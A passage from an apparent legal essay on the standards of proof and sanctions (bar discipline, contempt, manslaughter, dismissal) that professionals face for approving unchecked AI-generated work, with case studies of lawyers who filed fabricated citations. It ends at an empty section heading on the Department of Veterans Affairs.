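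*Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938) was an Australian divorce case in which a husband accused his wife of adultery. The trial judge dismissed his petition because he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. The High Court of Australia said this was the wrong standard but let the result stand. Justice Owen Dixon explained that a civil judge must actually be persuaded that an allegation is true. Whether the judge should be persuaded depends partly on the allegation's gravity, its inherent unlikelihood and the seriousness of the consequences. Dixon warned against relying on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". Australian disciplinary tribunals still follow this approach.

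The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a different view in *In re B* (2008). A girl had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and the trial judge could not decide whether it had happened. Lady Hale held that the standard of proof does not depend on the seriousness of the allegation or its consequences. A court may consider how likely an event is, but serious events are not always unlikely. She gave the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park, where London has its zoo. It is probably a dog if it is on the grass where people walk their dogs, but it may well be a lion if it is next to the lions' enclosure and the door is open.

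In *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), a former pupil of a residential school in British Columbia accused a supervisor of sexually assaulting him in the 1960s. The trial judge believed him, but the provincial appeal court reversed, partly because it thought such a grave accusation called for closer scrutiny of his inconsistent evidence. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the trial judge's finding. Justice Marshall Rothstein held that judges must scrutinise the evidence carefully in every civil case, not only in grave ones, and that evidence must always be "clear, convincing and cogent", which, despite the wording, is not the American middle standard.

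Canadian professional tribunals follow *McDougall*. One of them, Ontario's Law Society Tribunal, suspended Jisuh Lee for six months after she lied about using ChatGPT (Mach, 2026, *‘Out of character’*).

The disagreement matters for reviewers because the evidence against them is often indirect, as in the version of the doctor's case without a log. Dixon's warning about indirect inferences helps the doctor, and so does the threat to her career. Lady Hale's approach helps her much less, because skipping a check under time pressure is common and a panel has no particular reason to think it improbable. A panel that is 60 percent sure should find the allegation proved in London, but in Sydney it might reasonably say that it is not yet persuaded.

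### AI cases so far

Licensing bodies have disciplined several lawyers over unchecked AI content. The table lists the main examples and the standard of proof each body normally applies.

| Lawyer and body | Breach connected with AI | Standard of proof | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arleesha Wilson, Supreme Court of Ohio | Made arguments with no support in law; knowingly disobeyed a court | Clear and convincing evidence | Indefinite suspension, partly for other misconduct |
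| Thomas Neusom, Florida Supreme Court | Misrepresented legal authority; did not correct fabricated citations | Clear and convincing evidence | Two-year suspension, partly for other misconduct |
| Sepideh Ardestani, State Bar Court of California | Incompetence; moral turpitude through gross negligence | Clear and convincing evidence | 30-day suspension and a year's probation |
| Abishek Kumar, Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal | Repeatedly failed to verify submissions | Balance of probabilities | Struck off, also for a criminal conviction |
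| Omid Zareh, New York Appellate Division | Frivolous legal arguments | Preponderance of the evidence | Public censure |

The standard of proof made little difference to most of these results, because Wilson, Ardestani and Kumar all made admissions and Neusom did not attend his disciplinary hearing. The cases are more useful for understanding fault and penalties.

The AI matter alone, which involved four fake citations, would probably not have led to Wilson's indefinite suspension. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the complaint covered five client matters, and that she owed more than $647,000 in court judgments. Most of that came from a malpractice case brought by a couple whose roofing dispute she had mishandled. Her conduct over the citations was also serious. When a federal judge told her to produce the four cases, she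 sent 1,395 pages of other case law, and she admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a contempt hearing.

Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, makes the same point about the Florida case in *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* (2026). He notes that Neusom also ignored court orders, reargued points he had lost and filed a bankruptcy petition in bad faith to avoid an eviction. He worries that other bodies will cite the case as if one hallucination justified a suspension. He wants them to consider the lawyer's state of mind, the checks the lawyer made, the lawyer's response once somebody found the error, and the harm. He concedes that checking citations is a minimal requirement and that there is a respectable case for punishing failures severely. Still, a penalty based mainly on the error would treat a lawyer who checked carefully and missed something much like one who never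 checked.

The British case is harder to explain away. An English court had convicted Kumar, a foreign lawyer, of knowingly employing someone with no right to work in Britain. When the solicitors' regulator brought proceedings over the conviction, he responded with false citations generated by AI, though nobody alleged that he had done so dishonestly. Dino (2026) reports in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* that the tribunal thought either matter alone would have justified striking him off.

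This suggests that a lawyer in England can lose the right to practise over AI errors without any finding of dishonesty. But Kumar kept making the same mistake after the regulator pointed out the errors and referred him to a High Court ruling on fake citations. He sent a second set that was little better and an AI-drafted email with further mistakes. The tribunal might have found a lesser penalty sufficient if he had stopped after the first set.

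No comparable case against a doctor or teacher seems to have produced a published decision. Baggs (2026), in *Sanctions Frameworks for AI-Related Misconduct*, warns that British doctors who miss errors in AI-written medical notes could face their regulator, and that teachers could too, but all the actual cases she cites come from law. The difference makes sense because a court filing is public, an opponent has every incentive to look for mistakes in it, and an invented case is easy to expose. A wrong line in a patient's notes may go unnoticed for years and, when found, may look like an ordinary clinical error.

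Lawyers' cases also reach the licensing body more easily because courts and employers refer them. The U.S. Justice Department's internal ethics office referred two of the department's lawyers in November 2026, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). A referral can also target the person who wrote the draft. In the New York Courts' *Matter of Lewis*, a lawyer hired a freelancer online and filed his draft with only minor stylistic changes. A federal court fined the lawyer $1,500 over fake citations in the filing and ordered the lawyer to report the freelancer to the New York authorities.

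Ham (2026), in *When AI gets lawyers in trouble*, explains that California lawyers must report court sanctions to the State Bar themselves, with a threshold of $1,000. Judges are evidently aware of this threshold. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* describes a Los Angeles judge who set a sanction one cent below it. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered Lenden Webb, a California lawyer, to pay $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who filed fabricated citations. A judge can therefore influence whether the State Bar learns of a case by changing the fine by a dollar or two.

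### Gross negligence as moral turpitude in California

Section 6106 of California's Business and Professions Code lets the state discipline lawyers for acts of "moral turpitude, dishonesty or corruption". California's bar prosecutors argue that a lawyer can breach it through gross negligence as well as through dishonesty, by filing invented law without checking it.

The clearest example is Ardestani's case. The State Bar Court of California approved the *Stipulation re Facts, Conclusions of Law, and Disposition* in April 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. Ardestani had filed a motion in a wage dispute citing cases that did not exist or did not support her points, and she had done nothing to verify the citations. She first called the mistakes typographical, then blamed handwritten notes that she never produced. According to the stipulation,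 it remains unclear how the false citations got into the motion, and the State Bar did not need to prove that she had used AI.

She admitted two violations arising from the same act. The first was failing "recklessly and with gross negligence" to perform competently, which usually leads to suspension or a reprimand. The second was moral turpitude, which usually leads to disbarment or actual suspension. Classifying the act as moral turpitude therefore raises the starting point for the penalty, even if the facts are identical.

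The parties relied on *Drociak v. State Bar* (1991) as their precedent. The lawyer in that case had his client sign blank verifications, which are statements that the answers in a legal document are true. He later attached one to answers the client had never seen. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Drociak knew his client had not verified anything, whereas a lawyer who files an AI draft may honestly believe the cases are real.

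However, the lawyer does know whether he has checked the cases. If by signing he tells the court that he has, then signing an unchecked brief is a false statement about his own work, whatever he believes about them. This version of the theory is better, and it could also reach beyond law, since a doctor who approves a refusal arguably tells the patient that he has considered the file. As far as the published cases show, medical boards have not treated approving a refusal without reading the file as dishonest on this ground.

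Treating gross negligence as moral turpitude also weakens the protection that California's high standard of proof gives lawyers. Clear and convincing evidence of dishonesty is hard to get because it concerns what the lawyer believed, but the brief itself and an admission that nobody checked it can be clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence. With the lower fault standard, the State Bar can prove moral turpitude in cases where it might otherwise fail.

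Ardestani agreed to her discipline, so no judge had to rule on the theory in a contested case. *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors* (Konnath, 2026) reported that another Los Angeles lawyer had settled in February 2026 over invented quotations in appeal briefs. Dennis Block, a prominent landlords' lawyer, was facing probation by late July, according to *LA eviction lawyer Dennis Block faces probation over AI misuse, client charges* (Rynning, 2026). His case also involved improper fees. LAist reported that the charges over his AI filing alleged both a lack of diligence and moral turpitude.

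Steven Romeyn's case is harder to judge. The State Bar of California's *Notice of Disciplinary Charges* (2026) alleges that he "knew or was grossly negligent in not knowing" that his filing contained fabricated authority. Romeyn had told the trial court that he did not know the template came from AI, and that he had verified several of the citations but not all of them. If that is true, his review was partial, and whether that amounts to gross negligence may depend on how many citations he skipped and whether anything about them looked odd.

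### How one forum's finding carries into another

Many lawyers hold several licences or practise before several courts. When one forum disciplines a lawyer, the others usually follow without a new trial, a practice called reciprocal discipline. The main exceptions go back to *Selling v. Radford* (1917), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said it would normally accept a state's finding of misconduct unless the lawyer had no proper hearing, the proof was badly deficient (now called "infirmity of proof"), or there was another grave reason not to.

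The Ninth Circuit suspended Sethi for six months in June 2026. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals considered his right to appear before the Board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. Under the immigration rules, a certified copy of another federal court's suspension order was enough to suspend him immediately, and it created a presumption that he should be disciplined in the immigration system too. Sethi admitted that the Ninth Circuit had suspended him, but he disputed its finding that he had knowingly misled the judges and argued that he should have a hearing on that finding.

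The Board refused to lift the immediate suspension and held that he had not rebutted the presumption. It imposed a six-month suspension, starting the same day as the Ninth Circuit's, and rejected his offer to accept disclosure or verification requirements instead. He could ask the Board to reconsider if the Ninth Circuit's order were stayed or overturned.

Reciprocal proceedings reverse the burden of proof that applies in a contested immigration case such as *Landers*, where the government must prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The rules instead require the lawyer to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the proof was so deficient that the second body could not in good conscience accept the first one's conclusion. Raising a reasonable doubt, or making a good argument that the first court was wrong, is therefore not enough. The Ninth Circuit named no standard of proof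 when it inferred that Sethi knew his explanation was false, yet its finding took effect in a system that would have required clear and convincing evidence if the case had started there.

Zareh's case gives a better idea of what a body looks for when a lawyer raises this defence. He was one of the lawyers reviewing a brief that an associate had drafted for a federal court in Texas. The judge noticed that ChatGPT misdescribed at least one cited case in the same way as the brief, disbelieved the associate's denials and concluded that AI had written the brief. The judge thought Zareh probably had not known this, but found bad faith because he had joined in denying that anyone used AI while admitting that he had not checked the citations.

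Zareh then argued in New York that the proof was too weak. The New York Appellate Division rejected this defence in *Matter of Zareh* (2026) because the Texas judge had examined the errors in the brief, assessed the associate's credibility and considered Zareh's own account. Zareh also had three chances to answer the allegations. The ChatGPT comparison would be weak evidence alone, since a chatbot's later mistake cannot show who wrote an earlier one, but it was only part of the case. The New York judges asked whether the finding had a proper basis in evidence, not whether they would have made it themselves.

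An admission weakens the defence further. In *Matter of Matos*, the New York Appellate Division censured a lawyer who had admitted to the U.S. patent office that he took cases from blog posts and articles without reading the cases. According to the court, the patent office had already publicly reprimanded him for the same conduct and required him to take two hours of training on generative AI.

Professionals disciplined in one forum may not escape discipline in another by showing that the first used a lower standard of proof. In *In re Barach* (2008), the federal appeals court for New England accepted a Massachusetts suspension even though Massachusetts requires only a preponderance of the evidence in lawyer discipline. A forum can therefore give effect to another's finding that would have failed under its own standard. This gives a reviewer good reason to contest the facts at the first hearing,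 but that hearing may be about a $2,500 fine, and a full defence could easily cost more.

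## Criminal liability and contempt of court

Reviewers are hardest to punish in criminal courts, because the standard of proof is highest there and the prosecutor usually has to prove a worse state of mind as well. The insurer's doctor would probably not be convicted of any offence that requires recklessness, because in both versions of her case the panel was at most 60 percent sure that her conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness.

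A demanding fault standard also changes which fact the evidence must establish. A brief full of invented cases easily proves that the lawyer did not read them, but if the offence requires that he knew they were fake, the court must be just as sure that he knew. The lawyer is the best witness to what he knew, and a criminal defendant can refuse to testify.

Courts have mostly addressed this problem in contempt proceedings. Contempt of court is conduct that interferes with the administration of justice, and a judge can imprison someone for it.

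### The contempt threshold in *Ayinde*

In June 2025, after Mr Justice Ritchie had made £2,000 costs orders in *Ayinde*, two senior judges, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson, considered whether the lawyers in that case and in an unrelated one, *Al-Haroun*, should face contempt proceedings. Their judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), is the fullest English account of when an unchecked filing becomes a crime.

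A person can commit contempt by placing false material before a court and intending the court to treat it as genuine. Negligence about whether the material is false is not enough. The person must know that it is false or have no honest belief that it is true. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. (Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice can also be the separate offence of perverting the course of justice, which carries up to life. One barrister went to prison for 12 months over a fake authority, well before AI could have written it for him.)

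A judge who suspects contempt first decides whether the person may have committed it, which is the threshold, and then whether starting proceedings is the right response.

Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted the claim in *Ayinde* that cited five fake cases. She denied using AI for legal research and said the cases came from a list she had compiled from websites. On the evening before the hearing, she added that she might have relied on AI-generated search summaries without realising what they were. She could not produce the list because she had deleted it on a senior colleague's advice. Her solicitors could not find the cases online except in reports of the scandal.

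The judges saw two possible scenarios, and Forey met the threshold for contempt in both. Either she had deliberately cited fake cases, which was contempt, or she had used AI to produce them, in which case her denial in a signed witness statement was untrue and was itself contempt.

This reasoning is sound for deciding whether she *may* have committed contempt, but a prosecutor could not rely on it at trial. If a judge were 96 percent sure that one of the two scenarios was right and thought them equally likely, each would be 48 percent probable, so neither the charge about the filing nor the one about the witness statement would succeed. A prosecutor would also have to rule out the search summaries as the source, because they would make her denial mistaken rather than dishonest. The High Court set that possibility aside because nobody had offered evidence for it, but at a criminal trial the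 defence would not have to prove it.

The solicitor in *Al-Haroun*, Abid Hussain, was at least as careless. His client was claiming £89.4 million, and Hussain relied on legal research that the client had done himself with AI tools and search engines. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. But the judges were satisfied that Hussain had not realised this, so he did not meet the threshold for contempt. They were struck that one fake decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who was reading the papers, since someone trying to deceive her would not have chosen her name.

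The conduct of Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre that instructed Forey, also fell short of the threshold. He responded inadequately when the other side said the cases did not exist, but the judges had no basis to suspect that he had deliberately put false material before the court. They referred all three lawyers to their regulators.

The extent of the failure to check did not decide who met the threshold. Hussain admitted that he had verified nothing and gave a believable explanation. Forey's explanations were incoherent, and giving one of them may itself have been a contempt.

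The judges gave five reasons for not starting proceedings against her:

1. Summary contempt proceedings, which are meant to be quick, could not easily settle the disputed facts.
2. The people who trained, supervised and gave work to Forey might also be at fault, and a case against her alone could not examine that.
3. She had already faced public criticism and a referral to her regulator.
4. She was very junior, apparently out of her depth, and in difficult circumstances at home and at work.
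5. The judges' main concern was to make sure that lawyers understood the consequences of not checking AI research.

Only the first reason is about proof. The others would apply even if the evidence were overwhelming, so *Ayinde* only weakly supports the idea that the criminal standard protected her. The judges added that their decision was not a precedent.

The standard of proof more clearly decided the result in *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, an earlier case that the judgment summarises. Two people representing themselves had relied on a summary of a non-existent appeal decision, and said the summary came from their "extensive legal network". Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to summon them for contempt. He thought they might have known the summary was fake, but that a judge was unlikely to be sure of this to the criminal standard because nobody could compel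 them to say who had supplied the summary.

It is less clear whether rubber-stamping can itself amount to having "no honest belief". A lawyer who trusts the AI believes, however foolishly, that the cases are real, but one who signs without thinking about it arguably has no belief either way. Ritchie had found that Forey included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not", which is close to having no belief. But the High Court did not treat that finding as enough for contempt, and indifference would be hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt against anyone who said he had trusted the software.

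American courts can use the term contempt more broadly than English courts do. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the state's highest court held Stephen Aarons in direct contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him for discipline. His brief in a criminal appeal contained testimony from four nonexistent witnesses and false testimony attributed to three real people. He admitted using ChatGPT and not verifying the facts or the law before filing. In England those admissions would prove negligence, but a prosecutor would still have to show that he did not honestly believe the testimony was real.

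### Jisuh Lee before the court and the tribunal

Jisuh Lee's case in Ontario shows how differently a court and a licensing body can treat the same events. Lee, a Toronto lawyer with a 30-year career, represented a woman in a family case that had become an estate dispute. In May 2025 she argued a motion using a factum, or written argument, that linked to four cases. Three did not exist. In the fourth, the court had refused to remove an estate's trustees, but the factum claimed it had removed one.

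Justice Frederick Myers could not find the cases the lawyer had cited and asked her about AI. She denied using ChatGPT and said that her office did not normally use it. Myers then ordered her to show why he should not hold her in contempt. *AI Hallucinations Lawyers* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces his reasons, in which he acknowledged that the links might be wrong, that she might not have used AI, and that she might have misread the fourth case. He reminded her that she was presumed innocent.

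Lee apologised and said that her staff had prepared the factum with ChatGPT. She accepted that checking it had been her job. Myers ended the proceeding without finding her in contempt, on condition that she take a training course and not bill her client for the work. In the decision, which Sookman (2025) quotes, he reasoned that her apology and the public shaming had already served the purposes of a contempt hearing, and that she would probably have faced a small fine at most. He also thought that questions about her technological competence and supervision of staff were better left to the Law Society of Ontario, which licenses the province's lawyers.

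Lee had no staff to supervise. She had not employed an associate since 2020 or a student since the summer of 2024, and she had written the factum herself with ChatGPT. When a Law Society investigator asked who had prepared it, she at first refused to answer. Thiele (2026), in *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*, reports that she admitted the truth after the Law Society reminded her that she was legally required to answer. At the end of September 2025, she also wrote to Myers, unprompted, and confessed.

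Myers opened a second contempt proceeding in October and referred it to Ontario's attorney general. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Ko v. Li* (2026) describes the charge as deliberately making untruthful and misleading statements during the first proceeding. Law Times' *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court* reports that the prosecution also argues Lee had already committed criminal contempt by filing the factum, because not checking the citations was "indifference akin to recklessness".

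In July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal, which required proof only to the civil standard, suspended Lee for six months and ordered her to pay the Law Society $10,000.

| Proceeding | The failure to check | The later lies |
|---|---|---|
| First contempt proceeding, May 2025 | Ended on conditions, with no finding of contempt | Unknown to the judge |
| Law Society Tribunal, July 2026 | Found a breach of the duty of competence | Found that she knowingly deceived the court three times and misled the Law Society |
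| Second contempt proceeding, from October 2025 | Alleged by the prosecution but not in the judge's description of the charge | Alleged by both the judge and the prosecution |

The tribunal punished Lee both for relying on fake cases and for lying, but not equally. Mach quotes it as "concerned" by the reliance and "extremely troubled" by the lies. No criminal court has punished her for either. Reports from late July 2026 described the contempt case as pending, with proceedings expected later in the year, and no verdict appears to have been published since. *From hallucination to indictment* (Escott, 2025) gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison.

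Lee's lies should be much easier to prove than criminal fault in her failure to check. She has admitted in writing that she lied deliberately, out of fear and embarrassment. But Myers would not convict her immediately when she appeared without a lawyer in December 2025 and tried to resolve the case by confessing again. WeirFoulds' *The Saga of Ko v. Li* quotes him as saying her "insistence on confessing" had left him in a "procedural quandary". He appointed a criminal defence lawyer to advise the court on how to proceed fairly, and Lee later hired her own lawyers.

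The prosecution's theory about the factum is much weaker. It has some support, because Lee relied on two of the fake cases in oral argument and left out a certificate, required since 2024, that every authority in a factum is authentic. However, she told the Law Society that she had not known hallucinations existed until Myers confronted her, and the tribunal accepted that she did not knowingly rely on fake cases. If she did not know of the risk, she could not have consciously ignored it. The tribunal called her reliance "reckless", but it seems to have meant very careless, since it also accepted that she had little or no experience with the technology.

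Unlike the court, the Law Society could also require Lee to answer its questions. McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario’s Top Court Confirms that Section 11(c) of the Charter Applies* (2025) explains that nobody can force the accused to testify in Ontario contempt proceedings, and that the accuser must meet the criminal standard even in a civil contempt case. The court therefore needs more proof than the Law Society but has fewer ways to obtain it. Lee's case would probably have ended in May 2025 if the Law Society had not asked who the student was.

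A court or regulator may also be more lenient with a lawyer because the other is dealing with the same conduct. The English judges counted Forey's referral to her regulator as a reason not to start contempt proceedings. The Ontario tribunal counted the pending contempt case as a reason that six months was enough for Lee. This is fair to someone who faces punishment twice, but the first body may make allowance for a penalty that the second never imposes.

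### Whether not looking protects the reviewer

Contempt is mostly about deceiving a court, so it has little to do with reviewers in hospitals or insurance companies. If a patient dies, the more relevant English offence is gross negligence manslaughter, for which the prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk. Even so, the Court of Appeal's 2017 decision in *R v Rose* shows that the offence can be harder to prove against someone who never looked.

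In February 2012 Honey Rose, an optometrist at a branch of Boots in Ipswich, tested the eyes of seven-year-old Vincent Barker. A colleague had photographed the backs of his eyes, and the images showed swelling of the optic discs, a sign of dangerous pressure in the skull. The law required Rose to examine the backs of his eyes, but she did not look at the images or carry out a proper examination in any other way. She recorded no concerns. Vincent died five months later of a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons could have treated.

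A jury convicted Rose in 2016, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence of two years. The offence requires, among other things, that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a "serious and obvious risk of death". The trial judge had let the jury consider what Rose would have known if she had done her job and examined the eyes. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have considered only what a reasonable optometrist would have foreseen with the knowledge Rose actually had at the time, which was only that a child had come for a routine eye test. The court held that the chance of an examination revealing something fatal did not amount to an obvious risk of death, and it quashed her conviction.

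This puts a person who never looks in a better position than one who looks badly. If Rose had opened the images and ignored the swelling, the conviction might well have stood, because a reasonable optometrist looking at the same images would have seen the danger. Her failure to open them at all left her without that knowledge, which gave her a defence.

Sir Brian Leveson, who gave the judgment, worried that if courts judged professionals by what a missed test would have shown, any doctor who negligently skipped a routine blood test could be guilty of manslaughter whenever the patient turned out to have a fatal disease. The doctor's guilt would then depend largely on bad luck. He stressed that the court was not condoning what Rose had done, and said her serious breach of duty was a matter for her regulator.

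*Rose* creates a weaker incentive to skip checks than it first appears to. A reviewer who checks properly and acts on what she finds has nothing to fear from the decision, and one who skips the check can still lose her licence or her job. The decision matters most to someone without time to check properly. With 2.4 minutes a file, the insurer's doctor may be choosing between skimming it and not looking at it, and skimming carries the greater risk of a manslaughter charge.

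*Rose* would not necessarily protect her, though. An eye test is routine, but any doctor who reads a draft refusing to pay for a blood thinner would know that somebody thought the patient was at risk of a clot. If the patient had died, a prosecutor could argue that the draft alone made the danger obvious. How much a reviewer knows without opening the file depends on what the software shows on the approval screen, so its designers have some influence over who can be convicted.

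### Wilful blindness

Under the long-standing doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat a person who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as if he had known it. The standard American definition comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. A Hong Kong company had copied a French competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy.

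The U.S. Supreme Court held that willful blindness was enough to count as knowledge that the product infringed a patent. Borrowing from criminal law, Justice Samuel Alito set two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Alito intended this test to be harder to meet than recklessness.

Most rubber-stamping fails both parts of the test. Suppose the doctor knows that 2 percent of the AI system's drafts contain a serious error. If errors occur independently, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least one of the 200 drafts she approves in a day is wrong. But a criminal charge would normally concern a particular patient, and the chance that any particular draft is wrong is only 2 percent. She knows that she approves some drafts with errors, but she doesn't believe that the one in front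 of her has one. As AI systems improve, the error rate will fall, and the doctrine will become even less useful against reviewers who trust them blindly.

The requirement of deliberate action is another obstacle, because not opening a file is usually an omission. A court would probably find deliberate action if she had switched off the software's warnings or told an assistant to stop attaching hospital letters because they slowed her down.

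Wilful blindness would not have helped the prosecution in *Rose* either, since there was no sign that Rose suspected anything was wrong with the boy. The doctrine covers reviewers who have a specific suspicion and avoid confirming it, such as a lawyer who thinks a citation looks odd, decides not to search for it, and files it anyway. Reviewers who have simply stopped paying attention are probably far more common, and the doctrine does not cover them.

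### Prosecutions of drivers supervising automated cars

Prosecutors have had more success against people who were supposed to be watching an automated car. Like reviewers, these drivers are there to catch the mistakes of a machine that does most of the work, although they do not sign anything.

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in an Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Police concluded that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down shortly before the crash. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show. Federal crash investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. Prosecutors had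 already decided in 2019 not to charge the company.

A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment requires recklessness, a higher fault standard than that of negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires a gross failure to notice a serious risk. Vasquez formally admitted a worse state of mind than the original charge required, in return for a lighter penalty. Plea bargains often produce results like this, and they are poor evidence of what a prosecutor could have proved.

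Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in December 2019 when the car left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit another car, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot could steer, accelerate and brake, but Tesla told drivers to stay attentive. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. At a preliminary hearing in 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, and crash data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the collision. Riad later pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation.

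The judge at that hearing did find enough evidence for a trial, but this required only probable cause, a far lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. No jury decided in either case whether relying on a system that usually works is gross negligence. The defence could have argued that people's attention reliably drifts when a machine rarely needs them, so what looked like a gross departure from proper care was what most people would have done in that seat. The prosecution would have replied that watching the road was the whole job. The sentences are not evidence of which argument would have won, because both sides had reasons to avoid a trial.

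A more recent American case may not settle the question either. In September 2024 Pennsylvania police announced charges against a driver whose Ford had hit and killed two men on a Philadelphia highway while its hands-free system, BlueCruise, was on. The main charge was homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. If the prosecutor proves that the driver was drunk and that this caused the deaths, the court will not need to decide how closely a sober person should have been watching.

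## Dismissal and discipline at work

Employers need much less proof to dismiss someone than criminal courts need to convict, and in most of the United States a private employer needs none. Many reviewers are probably more likely to be dismissed than fined or prosecuted. Dismissal is also the hardest sanction to study, because employers seldom publish their reasons.

### At-will employment

In every American state except Montana, employment is at will by default, meaning that either side can end it at any time and for almost any reason. The insurer could dismiss the doctor on the day it heard about the stroke without asking whether she had opened the patient's file, and could do so even if a log showed that she had read every page.

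The law does forbid dismissal for some reasons, including race and retaliation for certain complaints. If the doctor had told a regulator that nobody could check 200 files a day, and the insurer dismissed her a week later, she might have a claim. But she would normally have to prove that her complaint was the real reason, and the insurer could easily cite the stroke instead.

Proof may start to matter only when she claims unemployment benefits after her dismissal. States commonly refuse them to people dismissed for misconduct, but the employer generally has to prove the misconduct, and ordinary carelessness usually doesn't count. The insurer could therefore be free to dismiss her but still lose a hearing over her benefits of a few hundred dollars a week.

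### Honest belief in Britain

British employees can challenge an unfair dismissal, usually after two years with the employer. The test for misconduct comes from the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *British Home Stores Ltd v Burchell* (1978). A department store had dismissed Miss Burchell because it believed she and several colleagues had been dishonest over staff purchases, which she denied. An industrial tribunal found the dismissal unfair. The appeal judges disagreed because the tribunal had confused the evidence that can justify a manager's conclusion with the stronger evidence a prosecutor would want.

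Under *Burchell*, the employer must meet three conditions:

1. It honestly believed that the employee was guilty of the misconduct.
2. It had reasonable grounds for that belief.
3. It had investigated as much as was reasonable in the circumstances.

Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases* explains that the employer does not have to prove that the misconduct happened. The law firm DavidsonMorris (2025) says the employer need only be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that it did.

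In *Foley v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal held in 2000 that a tribunal must ask whether dismissal fell within the "band or range of reasonable responses" open to a reasonable employer, not what the tribunal itself would have done. theHRDIRECTOR's *Scope of misconduct investigation must be reasonable in all the circumstances* notes that a later case, *Sainsbury's v Hitt*, applied the same test to the employer's investigation. A tribunal may therefore have to find a dismissal fair even if it thinks the employee was probably innocent.

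In the version of the doctor's case without a log, a manager who was 60 percent sure that she never looked at the file could honestly believe it, and the colleague's account of batch approvals would give him reasonable grounds. He would be most likely to fall short on the investigation, which would require him to hear from both the doctor and the colleague and check whether any other system had recorded what she did that day. In the version with the log, nobody could dispute the carelessness, but dismissing a good employee over one overlooked letter might well fall outside the band of reasonable responses, particularly when the insurer had set the pace of her work.

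Under *Burchell*, some wrongful sanctions count as fair dismissals, and not every judge is comfortable with that. Newman's *Misconduct dismissals* reports that Lady Hale, who explained the civil standard in *In re B*, later appeared to suggest as President of the Supreme Court that *Burchell* might be wrong. Nobody had argued the point in the case before her, so the test survived. The Court of Appeal had defended it in *Foley* on the ground that Parliament had amended the law on unfair dismissal without changing the test. That is a reason for judges to keep the test, but it doesn't show that the test is fair.

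### Just cause and arbitration

American union contracts usually allow dismissal only for just cause and send disputes to a private arbitrator whose decision the courts rarely overturn. The employer bears the burden of proof. Unlike a British tribunal, the arbitrator normally decides whether the misconduct happened.

Most contracts do not specify a standard of proof, so arbitrators choose their own. Many require a preponderance of the evidence for ordinary misconduct, but clear and convincing evidence when the charge involves dishonesty or a crime, because such a finding can hurt a worker's future job prospects. A few have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and others say only whether the evidence persuaded them.

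If the doctor had a contract like this, the outcome of her case without a log could depend on how the insurer worded the charge. A 60 percent probability that she never looked at the file is enough to prove careless work by a preponderance of the evidence. If the insurer accused her of falsely certifying that she had reviewed the file, the arbitrator might require clear and convincing evidence, and the charge would then fail. The insurer therefore has an incentive to charge carelessness. California's bar prosecutors have the opposite incentive, because they must meet the same standard of proof for either charge and moral turpitude carries the heavier penalty.

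Arbitrators can also reduce the penalty. Many draw on seven questions that the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out in the 1960s, including whether the employer warned the worker, investigated fairly and treated other workers the same way. In the version with the log, an arbitrator would probably replace dismissal with a warning, especially if the doctor's colleagues also approved a draft every 2.4 minutes and the insurer had never objected.

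### A lower standard at the Department of Veterans Affairs

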